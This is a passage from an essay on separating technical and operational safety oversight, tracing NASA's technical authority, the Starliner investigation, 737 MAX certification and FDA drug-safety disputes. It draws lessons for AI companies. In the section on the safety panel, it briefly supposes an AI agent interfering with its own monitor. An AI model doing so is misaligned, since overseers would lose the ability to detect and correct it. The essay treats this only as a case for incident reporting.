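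Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, decided within about a year to change this arrangement and move technical authority into the existing engineering departments at the field centres, where engineers already worked on the hardware. These engineers report to the administrator through their centre director, while programme managers report through a different chain, so the two lines meet only at the administrator.

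Griffin wanted three separate statements before each flight. The technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe operation, the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and the safety office certifies that the manager has complied. The Navy divides these roles similarly.

| Arrangement | Who sets requirements and grants exceptions | Who checks compliance | Who pays the engineers |
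|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Technical authority | Safety and quality assurance office | Funding outside the programme manager's control |
| Space shuttle in 2003 | The shuttle programme | Safety offices that relied on the programme for money | Mostly the programme |
| NASA's warrant holders | Individual experts | Safety offices | A central fund |
| NASA since 2006 | Engineering departments at the field centres | Safety offices | Funding outside the programme |

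NASA's project management rules also set out how to escalate a disagreement. For example, an engineer who thinks a thruster is unsafe can accept the manager's decision, object but support it anyway, or ask for a formal dissent. If she asks for a dissent and the issue is important enough, she and the manager write down the facts they agree on, where they differ and why, and what each recommends. They present this together to the next level of both the programme and the technical authority. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can appeal again, as far as the administrator.

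A joint document makes it harder for a manager to play down an objection until it is dropped, as happened with the foam. It doesn't help if the engineer never registers a dissent, perhaps because she has to work with the same manager next year. The manager can also go ahead "at risk" during a dispute with the technical authority, after informing the next level of that authority.

NASA is stricter when a decision leaves a risk to human life. The technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, the manager must accept it, and the people who will take the risk, usually astronauts, must consent. This gives people with operational experience a veto. But astronauts can weigh only the dangers they know about, so their consent depends on what engineers and managers have told them.

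### Starliner and the pressure to have two spacecraft

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. The trip was meant to last 8 to 14 days. Five thrusters failed on the way in, and for a time the capsule couldn't move forward. The mission team got four of them working again and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing over whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. NASA sent the capsule back empty, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

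NASA released its Starliner investigation report on 19 February 2026. The report has 312 pages, and its organisational section draws on 66 interviews, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Tests before 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits allowed, and thrusters failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk without resolving whether the thrusters would overheat. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that earlier investigations had often stopped before reaching the direct cause, or had accepted a failure as an unexplained anomaly. Shuttle managers had treated foam in much the same way.

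During the mission, technical teams complained that they didn't have enough time to analyse data. Some interviewees thought that strong personalities at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for Starliner and presenting the data too optimistically. One said that disagreeing with them felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Others had the impression that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia board had criticised the same reversal of the burden of proof 23 years earlier.

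According to a passage of the report reproduced in Roberto (2026), leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing conveyed "a posture of risk acceptance", which divided the joint team and eroded trust. The report attributes the readiness to undock to "operational leadership". The leaders' willingness to accept the risk probably came from their stake in the programme rather than from their knowledge of running missions. Witnesses believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched, and NASA has acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influenced engineering and operational decisions.

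The schedule added to the strain, as the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch date. People who are always a few months from a launch have little time for questions that might take a year to answer. Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Central Florida Public Media, *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*, 2026).

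Still, the cautious side won the most important argument, and Starliner returned without its crew. The decision looks wise in hindsight, because another thruster failed during the return, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone on board. Dissent could still change a decision at NASA, but the process was exhausting and left little trust behind. A formal route for dissent isn't much help if engineers don't know which meeting will make the decision. The mission's management meetings had no published agenda, and people felt they had to attend every one in case it settled how the crew would get home.

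The interviews are recollections of a bitter dispute, and the quotations don't show how many people shared each view. However, the report's three root causes don't depend on those recollections: NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme, Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, and a culture that accepted more risk to keep two providers. Boeing responded that it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and "driven significant cultural changes".

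### The safety panel's four principles

Six days after the Starliner report, NASA published the 2025 annual report of its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress created in 1968. *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) lists the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources, and sustained commitment from leaders.

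Starliner shows that engineers overseeing a programme need technical information as well as independence. NASA bought the capsule under a fixed-price contract that treated it largely as a service, although Boeing was still developing it. The panel, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, says that NASA's responsibility for risk was at times at odds with this "'services contract' mentality". NASA's engineers could be independent of the programme manager and still know too little about the thrusters, because Boeing had the details. The panel wants future contracts to give NASA as much technical insight as its responsibility for the crew requires.

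The panel also criticised NASA for not declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" when Starliner's thrusters failed. Without a declaration, staff at NASA and Boeing were unsure who had the authority to make decisions and who was responsible for the risk. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that a declaration soon after docking would have dramatically improved communication about who was deciding and how. The panel recommends requiring a declaration for any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

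AI companies could copy this reform with little effort. Staff who notice an agent interfering with its own monitor may reasonably wonder whether they have found a bug or a safety incident, and how they classify it affects who hears about it. A clear rule would let them reach someone outside their own team without first having to convince colleagues that it is a safety incident. A rule written too broadly would send reviewers too many trivial reports, so companies would need to test the trigger against past incidents.

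The panel has no veto. After the Columbia accident, Congress required it to report every year on NASA's safety culture and its compliance with the accident investigation board's recommendations, according to NASA's page on the panel. The report goes to both Congress and the administrator. America's AI testing centre, which stopped publishing its safety findings in 2026, could benefit from a similar reporting duty.

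### Too little independence or too little knowledge

NASA's repeated trouble has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The first is that NASA had a sensible separation on paper but never gave the checkers enough money or independence. The second is that a separate office gradually loses touch with daily work, until it no longer knows enough to challenge anyone.

*What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleague Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld, provides evidence for both. It describes a shuttle safety panel founded in 1981, whose members came from the safety organisations. The programme first asked to send some people as advisers. After a few years they became members, and then began to take leading roles. By 2000 the panel had more programme representatives than safety engineers, and its chair came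 from the programme.

The panel also ended up reviewing only problems that the programme considered unfamiliar. The programme had classed foam as familiar, so the panel stopped reviewing it without anyone having to suppress a warning.

Inviting the programme's people as advisers was reasonable, because they presumably knew things that the safety engineers needed to hear. But they came from the side that controlled the budget, and nothing stopped them from taking control. A mixed panel needs rules about who may chair it and who sets its agenda, or the side with more money and staff can gradually take it over.

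Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld also insist that safety engineers need independence from project management "but not engineering". After Challenger, NASA had put its new safety group in a quality organisation, away from the engineers who designed the hardware. The Columbia board found that system safety had become separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence design. In meetings, safety staff usually had less information than the people they faced, and poorer means of analysing it, so it was often easiest to approve whatever the programme proposed.

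The Columbia evidence favours lack of independence as the main explanation for the safety staff's silence. Distance can't explain all of it, since safety staff were in the rooms where people discussed the foam. They lacked their own budget and the means to run their own analysis. But more money for an office that designers ignored would only have produced better reports. NASA might have learned more from its warrant holders, who had central funding and expertise, if it had kept them for longer than a year or so.

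Starliner offers stronger evidence of lost knowledge. The Space Review reported that investigators found NASA's early hands-off approach had kept it from learning enough about the capsule to accept it as a service. But the whole agency had moved away from the work, including the managers who wanted to fly. That distance didn't come from separating NASA's engineers from its programme managers, so recombining the two groups wouldn't have fixed it. As in the two-reviewer model, another NASA approval would have added little if every reviewer relied on the same incomplete information from Boeing.

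Griffin's decision to put technical authority inside engineering departments fits Leveson's principle, because the engineers stay close to the hardware but outside the programme's chain of command. However, an engineer who has helped design a thruster for five years may be slow to see its faults, and her department may depend on the same programme for future work. The Navy's separate compliance office partly guards against this by checking for proof that the engineers' rules have been followed, instead of relying on the engineers' confidence.

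An AI company could follow the Navy by paying its evaluators from a budget that the product team doesn't control, and having them spend several months at a time with the staff who run and monitor its models. The evaluators would still report to someone outside the product team. They would hear about shortcuts and ignored alarms, and nobody they worked beside could cut their funding for reporting them.

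Success can also lead an organisation to weaken its safety work, a problem its structure can't solve. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe a loop in which fixing problems makes people complacent, complacency leads to cuts in safety work, and the cuts look harmless because accidents are rare. They suggest that standards enforced from outside could hold safety work steady when budgets tighten. The shuttle programme's purchasing power had fallen by 40% over a decade, and its managers could always find a safety review that seemed unnecessary given recent flights.

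NASA is now running that risk again. It lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, or 22% of its workforce, and the cuts had already affected 25 of its 36 largest projects, according to Space Explored's *NASA can build what's next but replacing decades of experience is harder* (2026). Some teams had fewer experienced people available to review technical decisions. The agency's technical authorities can keep all their formal powers and still become weaker if they have too few people to read the test data and spot problems.

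NASA has since resumed hiring. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon* describes a new scheme that hires technical staff for two-year terms that can lead to permanent jobs. This may fill vacancies quickly, but someone who hopes to be kept on may hesitate to file a formal dissent, and an engineer who leaves after two years may never see how the hardware she approved performs in flight.

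## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification engineers and pilot-training experts in separate offices

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates technical from operational expertise more clearly than the Navy or NASA does. Its certification engineers decide whether an aircraft's design is safe enough, and its flight-operations specialists decide what pilots must learn before they fly it. Both groups approved the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The specialists who set the pilots' training hadn't known how powerful Boeing had made that software.

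Besides separating its certification engineers from its pilot-training experts, the FAA had handed many of its checks to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing withheld or played down important facts. The official investigations covered all three problems but gave them different weight.

### One aircraft, two approvals

The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service employs the engineers who judge designs. The agency's Flight Standards Service takes part in certification through Aircraft Evaluation Groups, whose inspectors specialise in how airlines fly and maintain aircraft. For a large jet, members of the group form a Flight Standardization Board to work out what training pilots need. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a review of the FAA's aircraft certification process, describes Flight Standards as a separate organisation with its own "policies, guidance, leadership, and culture".

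FAA procedures call for the evaluation group to join a project at the start. Its tasks include assessing the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The group advises the engineers on the design but doesn't approve it, whereas its judgement largely determines pilot training.

The FAA grades the training pilots need to switch between related aircraft on a scale from A to E. Level A can be as little as reading a bulletin, and Level B can be a computer course with a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than 16 hours of Level B training for the MAX. This would save airlines money, but it also gave Boeing a reason to present every new feature as a small change.

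### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX's engines were too big to hang where the old ones had, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. With the engines there, the nose tended to rise too far in some steep manoeuvres, and the pilot's control column didn't resist as smoothly as the FAA requires. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

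*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed history. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Even so, on 1 November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing later cited this test repeatedly in internal documents but never told the FAA about it.

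In June 2013, Boeing employees recorded their worry that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, which earlier 737s already had. A Boeing employee authorised by the FAA to do certification work on its behalf approved the plan.

The FAA was concerned that the many small changes in the MAX might together require more than Level B training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering the changes together and that the FAA's guidance didn't require it. The FAA accepted this on 26 January 2016, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

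Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. At 8:00 on 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before.

At 11:16 the same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an official in the FAA's Seattle evaluation group to ask permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. He said the system operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about it.

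That June, another Boeing test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to rebalance the aircraft. One engineer wrote that a pilot who fought the system could leave the aircraft badly out of trim, but he didn't think this was a safety issue. Boeing's experts met on 22 June and decided no redesign was needed, because crews could handle this with familiar techniques.

FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of training said they didn't, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which describes the Transportation Department inspector general's timeline. Boeing had filed no documents detailing the change. The inspector general concluded that the company had failed to report the scope of its changes to MCAS and their possible effects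 on safety, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). In January 2017 Boeing also asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the tables listing differences between the old and new aircraft. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed near Jakarta with 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling uncommanded stabiliser movement, but the order didn't mention MCAS. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November.

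The FAA began its own detailed analysis in January 2019. Several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that this was the first time anyone had given them a full picture of how MCAS worked, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. At the end of that month, Boeing was still telling the evaluation group that it had valid reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

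### Two judgements that relied on each other

Boeing's engineers judged an unwanted MCAS activation tolerable because they expected pilots to correct it immediately. They considered repeated activations no worse than one because they expected the crew to rebalance the aircraft each time. The evaluation group agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual because it understood that the system would hardly ever act, but that understanding was based on a milder design that no longer existed. The engineers were therefore relying on pilots to correct a system that the manual did not mention.

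This is an interface fault, and a more serious one than the unchecked recommendations on the invented hospital's night shift. The evaluation group had the authority to question Boeing's assumptions about pilots and to refuse to remove MCAS from the manual. But that authority was of little use because the group's official didn't know that the system had changed that morning.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the training board, with the information it had, wouldn't have known that anything important was missing. It also observed that certification test pilots may not fully understand airline operations, while pilots who evaluate operations may not fully understand certification.

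Even the operational specialists knew only part of how airline pilots work. The review found that the evaluation group's pilots weren't representative of airline pilots, and that the group's evaluation flights didn't assess crew performance. The first officer of the Ethiopian flight had 207 hours on Boeing 737s. An experienced inspector may find it hard to imagine how confusing several simultaneous alarms are to someone that new. The review's members wanted the FAA to use ordinary airline captains and first officers, with a range of experience, whenever it assesses this kind of training outside an aircraft.

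They also wanted more specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. The FAA had very few in certification, although their work involves both the design and its users. Putting inspectors and engineers in the same office wouldn't have supplied that knowledge.

### Boundary, delegation or concealment?

The strongest case against separating the offices comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which found that certification staff and the evaluation group communicated too poorly for the group to understand what MCAS meant in airline service. But information from flight-test staff also didn't reach the engineers, even though both worked in certification. Merging the two services wouldn't necessarily have fixed that.

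The engineers' knowledge was incomplete too, because Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to groups that weren't in close contact. The review's members believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document on an unusual feature. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS.

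Delegation had removed some of the FAA's own checks. US law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. The FAA had about 7,500 such designees across the industry and about 1,340 staff in its certification service. The special committee counted 93 certification plans for the MAX, of which the FAA initially delegated 35. The House committee found that the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 plans by November 2016.

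Two of the documents that covered MCAS show how this happened. In 2015 the FAA decided to keep approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis for itself. Boeing submitted the analysis in November 2016, and a month later the FAA accepted it and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the analysis of the flight-control computer because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version.

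The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software later than the one that worked only at high speed. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that extending MCAS to low speeds didn't require updating the analysis. Boeing also didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker used a system with the same name. But the tanker's version compared at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

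The review's members objected to the FAA's weak supervision, but didn't think extensive delegation was unsafe in itself. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was short of specialists, some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical features, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. The House committee was harsher, describing the FAA's oversight as "grossly insufficient" and blaming regulatory capture.

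Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House committee that it had repeatedly named the system to regulators and described it as new, that it had told the FAA about the wider speed range, and that FAA staff had observed the stronger version in flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing hadn't concealed the existence of MCAS, but criticized how Boeing described the system and its failure to share the test result. The committee found it difficult to say whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone. The FAA responded to the inspector general's timeline by saying that certification relies on "complete, candid information from manufacturers" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2020).

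No investigation assigned percentages to the three explanations, but their emphasis differs.

| Investigation | Boundary between the offices | Delegation to Boeing's staff | What Boeing withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | A major weakness, which left training experts unable to judge MCAS | Acceptable in principle, but the FAA supervised it too thinly | Incomplete, scattered and outdated documents, with no finding on intent |
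| Special committee, January 2020 | A possible "disconnect" that needs clearer roles | Effective and worth keeping | Room for better communication, with no blame assigned |
| Department of Transportation OIG, 2020 and 2021 | Communication gaps that made certification less effective | A serious weakness, because Boeing's designees lacked independence | A serious problem, because Boeing presented MCAS as a minor change |
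| House committee, September 2020 | Poor communication inside the FAA, as one of several failures | A major failure, with conflicts of interest | A major failure, including the unshared test result |

Changing one thing at a time gives a rough idea of which problem mattered most. If the FAA had merged the two services but Boeing had sent the same documents, a training specialist might have heard about the stronger MCAS from a colleague in flight testing. But the certification engineers already worked in the same service as those colleagues and hadn't heard about it. If the FAA had delegated nothing, its engineers would have had to approve a safety analysis that didn't cover the stronger version. They could have caught the omission only by comparing the analysis with the software Boeing was testing.

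If Boeing had sent both offices a plain account of the redesign and the ten-second test, the evaluation group would have had a strong reason to keep MCAS in the manual, and the engineers to reopen the safety analysis. The missing information therefore looks like the most important of the three causes. The boundary between the offices made the omission easier to miss, and it let Boeing get approval from an official who had no regular contact with anyone who knew more about the system.

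### The committee that found the system effective

The special committee of five safety experts reached a much more favourable verdict than the other investigations. It described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process and that the FAA had delegated appropriately. It judged the certification system effective overall and warned against dismantling it. The experts it consulted said that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft wouldn't have led to closer scrutiny or a safer design.

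The committee pointed to a fall in the US air carrier fatality rate from 80.9 deaths per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. But those figures don't include the people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia. They also reflect everything that makes flying safe, including air traffic control and maintenance, so they are weak evidence of how well the two offices share information.

Still, the FAA had certified other aircraft under the same arrangement without similar disasters, which is a reason not to blame the separation between the offices too much. The arrangement seems to have worked tolerably when manufacturers explained their changes fully, but it offered little protection when a manufacturer understated a change.

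The special committee's finding that everyone had followed the process also doesn't contradict the criticism. The House committee argued that two crashes of an aircraft that met the rules were evidence that the rules were flawed. Even the special committee wanted the evaluation group to join early enough to assess operational assumptions and to stay involved enough to learn about later design changes. If the FAA had worked that way in 2016, someone would have had to tell the Seattle official about the redesign.

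### Merger or a duty to share

None of these investigations proposed merging the two services. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's members recommended "the integration of certification and operational functions during the certification process", which leaves both offices in place. They wanted the evaluation group more deeply involved, and suggested studying whether its pilots would benefit from training in certification flight tests. They also proposed that a system's description should stay in a manual unless certification, operations, maintenance and human-factors staff all agreed to remove it, which would give each discipline a veto over that narrow decision.

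Their most useful proposal was to tell the evaluation group about every difference between related aircraft, whether or not engineers thought it mattered for safety. A duty to share only significant changes would have failed here. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and Boeing didn't identify MCAS as one, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. However, an evaluation group told about every change may overlook an important one.

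An AI oversight body could limit the number of notices by choosing two triggers. Developers would have to notify both technical and operational experts whenever a system became able to do more without a person's command, or whenever its safety case began to rely on a person's reaction. The MCAS redesign would have met the first trigger, and the assumption that pilots would correct MCAS immediately would have met the second. Neither trigger requires the developer to admit that a change is dangerous. Developers would need to check the triggers frequently, because they can change an AI agent's permissions far more often than Boeing redesigns an airliner.

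In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and to report later changes to that system. Manuals must describe such systems. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour on which the feature relies.

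The act also moves partway towards a mixed office. When a manufacturer applies for a type certificate for an airliner, the FAA must assemble a team that includes certification and flight standards staff, along with experts in human factors and software. The team coordinates the review and advises the agency's head, but its members' home offices continue to exist. If the team works as intended, an engineer and a training specialist will hear about a redesign at the same meeting.

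In July 2017, four months after it certified the MAX, the FAA regrouped its certification service by function instead of by product, and Flight Standards by function instead of by region, to make their work more consistent and efficient. The two remained separate, and in 2020 the special committee still saw a potential disconnect between design and operations.

Later evidence suggests that the reforms are incomplete. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a National Academies study required by the 2020 act, found that for most types of operation the FAA's safety organisation had no mechanism for managing risk across the offices that certify technology, personnel and operators. It recommended new positions for officials who could examine all three together and certify a novel proposal as a whole. This is the closest any of these reports comes to recommending a mixed office with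 the power to decide, but it applies only to changes too new for existing methods to assess.

The inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations in February 2021, and the FAA accepted them all. Two were still open in June 2026: updating the FAA's rule for certifying changes to existing aircraft, and setting procedures for the evaluation groups, including formal records of what they approve.

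## The US drug regulator: reviewers before approval and safety monitors after it

The aviation regulator's two offices both did their main work on the 737 MAX before airlines flew it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides its experts mainly by whether they work before or after a drug's approval. One office reviews each new drug and decides whether a company may sell it, and another studies the harm drugs do once patients are taking them. For most of its history, the second office could only advise. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to add a warning or seek the drug's withdrawal, and critics said it was reluctant to find fault with its own approvals.

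### Who decided what

The reviewers and the safety monitors work in separate offices of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. *Drug Safety* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how the two offices differed.

| In fiscal year 2005 | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Reviewing drugs before approval and deciding on safety actions afterwards | Studying harm from drugs in use |
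| Key staff | Physicians | Pharmacists and epidemiologists |
| Usual evidence | Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance | Reports of side effects and studies of medical records |
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Share paid by industry fees | 52% | 28% |

The split between reviewers and safety staff only roughly matches the one between technical and operational expertise. Many reviewers are also physicians who know the disease and the alternative treatments, while the safety staff mostly know patients through databases, and neither office has a ward nurse's everyday knowledge.

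When a concern arose, the safety office usually wrote an analysis for the new-drugs office, which then decided what to do. The safety office's main monitoring division completed about 600 of these analyses in fiscal year 2004. The new-drugs office requested 71% of them, and the division initiated only 7% itself.

The FDA as a whole also had limited powers. It could withdraw a drug's approval but rarely did, and companies had made all ten safety withdrawals since 2000 voluntarily. It had to negotiate label changes with companies, and it could usually request but not require studies of a drug already on sale. According to one estimate GAO cited, companies completed 24% of their post-approval studies between 1991 and 2003.

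### Vioxx

In May 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. The agency later said that trials in about 5,000 patients taking Vioxx had shown no increased risk of heart attack. David Graham, a senior scientist in the safety office, disagreed. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), he told the Senate Finance Committee that one Merck study from before approval had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attack risk.

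A larger Merck trial, VIGOR, compared a high dose of Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Its results in November 2000 showed that patients on Vioxx had five times the heart attack risk of those on naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The trial couldn't show whether Merck was right because it had no placebo group. A placebo would have left patients with rheumatoid arthritis without pain relief.

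The safety office's evidence was no better. Suppose a painkiller doubles the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. Among a million people who take it for a year, it causes 5,000 extra heart attacks. But a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller, so few of them will lead to a report. In 2001 the safety office analysed the reports on Vioxx and concluded that it couldn't tell from them whether the drug was responsible.

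In April 2002, almost a year and a half after VIGOR, the FDA approved a new label that described the heart risk, though not in the "Warnings" section, and advised against long-term use of the high dose. Graham said the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

By then, Graham was working with the health provider Kaiser Permanente on a study partly funded by the FDA. It covered 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. High doses of Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death to 3.7 times the risk with Celebrex, a rival drug, and low doses raised it to 1.5 times.

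In August 2004 Graham showed his managers a conference poster concluding that nobody should use the high dose of Vioxx. He testified that they pressured him to change the conclusion and threatened to stop him presenting the poster. The head of the new-drugs office suggested changing the conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. On 22 September, a manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx, after a trial in patients at risk of colon polyps found more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with a placebo. The difference had appeared after 18 months of treatment.

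Graham estimated from the risks in Merck's trials that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His Kaiser study gave a figure of nearly 28,000.

Kweder (2004), in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, answered Graham for the agency as deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, the office he was criticising. She testified that scientists in both offices had raised legitimate questions about the study's design and statistics. She said the evidence didn't support a recommendation never to use the high dose, and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. She also credited the withdrawal to the FDA's insistence that Merck's long trials monitor heart risks.

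### Would an independent office have stopped Vioxx sooner?

The email about a warning the FDA was "not contemplating" is the best evidence for Graham's view, if he described it fairly. An official seemed to want the evidence to fit the agency's policy, when a regulator should base its policy on the evidence. The reviewers' belief in their own earlier decision would be enough to cause this, without the bribes a company pays in the economists' model of separate monitors before and after an accident.

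But the timing weakens Vioxx as an argument for independence. In 2001 the safety office didn't think its reports proved anything, and the strongest warning came from a trial the reviewers were already examining. Merck withdrew the drug only weeks after Graham had his results. His own office's managers also opposed him, and he called them the second greatest obstacle to dealing with drug risks, after the reviewers. An independent office run by the same managers might not have acted.

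An office with more power might have ordered a trial in 2001 to measure the heart risk, or insisted on a more prominent warning. But the FDA as a whole lacked the power to do either, so part of the delay was not due to how it arranged its staff.

Graham also objected to the standard of proof. Before approval, a company has to show that its drug works, so uncertainty counts against the drug. After approval, Graham argued, the FDA gave the drug the benefit of the doubt, treating it as safe until someone proved otherwise with 95% certainty. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella unless the chance of rain is at least 95%. A statistical test doesn't give the probability that a drug is dangerous, but his complaint about who gets the benefit of the doubt still holds. An independent office would have the same problem if it kept the same standard.

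### Advice that fell into a "black hole"

GAO examined four other drugs and interviewed staff in both offices. Several said the offices usually agreed. When they disagreed, safety staff often never learned what had happened to their recommendations, which some said fell into a "black hole" or "abyss". The safety office couldn't list the actions its staff had recommended in 2004 because it didn't track them. The office had had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting.

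Nobody had settled whether safety staff should make recommendations. In 2002 they concluded that Arava, an arthritis drug, should come off the market because of liver damage. The head of the responsible review division replied that making recommendations was not their role. When outside advisers met to discuss Arava in March 2003, the division presented its own safety analysis and didn't let the safety staff present theirs, because it thought the staff had misclassified some cases.

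In February 2004, FDA managers stopped a safety epidemiologist from presenting his analysis linking antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The new-drugs office thought that companies had classified the cases inconsistently and wanted outside experts to check them. Racoosin (2025), a retired FDA safety official, recalls in the talk *Accumulated wisdom from 3 decades of pre- and postmarket safety review* that ten specialists then reclassified the cases without knowing who had taken which drug. The FDA presented the new results that September and added a boxed warning, its most serious kind, to the whole class of drugs.

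The epidemiologist was right about the danger, though the reviewers were also right that better classification would produce stronger evidence. But he had also proposed discouraging the use of all but one of the drugs for childhood depression while that work continued. The advisers could have considered this interim measure if they had heard his analysis. The heads of the drug centre and the new-drugs office later told GAO that restricting him had been a mistake.

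Disagreements could last for months even when the safety evidence was good, as happened with Bextra, another painkiller. Severe skin reactions are rare, so reports of them stand out more than reports of heart attacks do. In March 2004 safety staff found that the rate of these reactions with Bextra was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs and asked for a boxed warning. The review division agreed about five months later, after requesting another analysis. In 2005 the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug, partly because of these reactions.

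The disagreement wasn't always between the two offices. Some staff in both wanted tougher action against Propulsid, a heartburn drug that could disturb the heart's rhythm, but the FDA chose to change the label again. Researchers, including some from the safety office, later found that a 1998 warning hadn't significantly reduced prescriptions to patients who shouldn't have been taking the drug. That finding is useful operational knowledge, because it shows that an accurate label can have little effect if doctors don't follow it.

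### An independent body or joint authority

Graham told the Senate that it was "an inherent conflict of interest" for the group that approved a drug to decide what to do about its dangers. He recalled that a panel in the late 1970s had recommended a separate safety operation with full regulatory powers. Consumer groups and some academics also wanted one, and Senators Charles Grassley and Chris Dodd backed a bill to create a separate office within the FDA, according to the journalist Jill Wechsler. Even Kweder called the idea "worth looking carefully at", as quoted in Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004).

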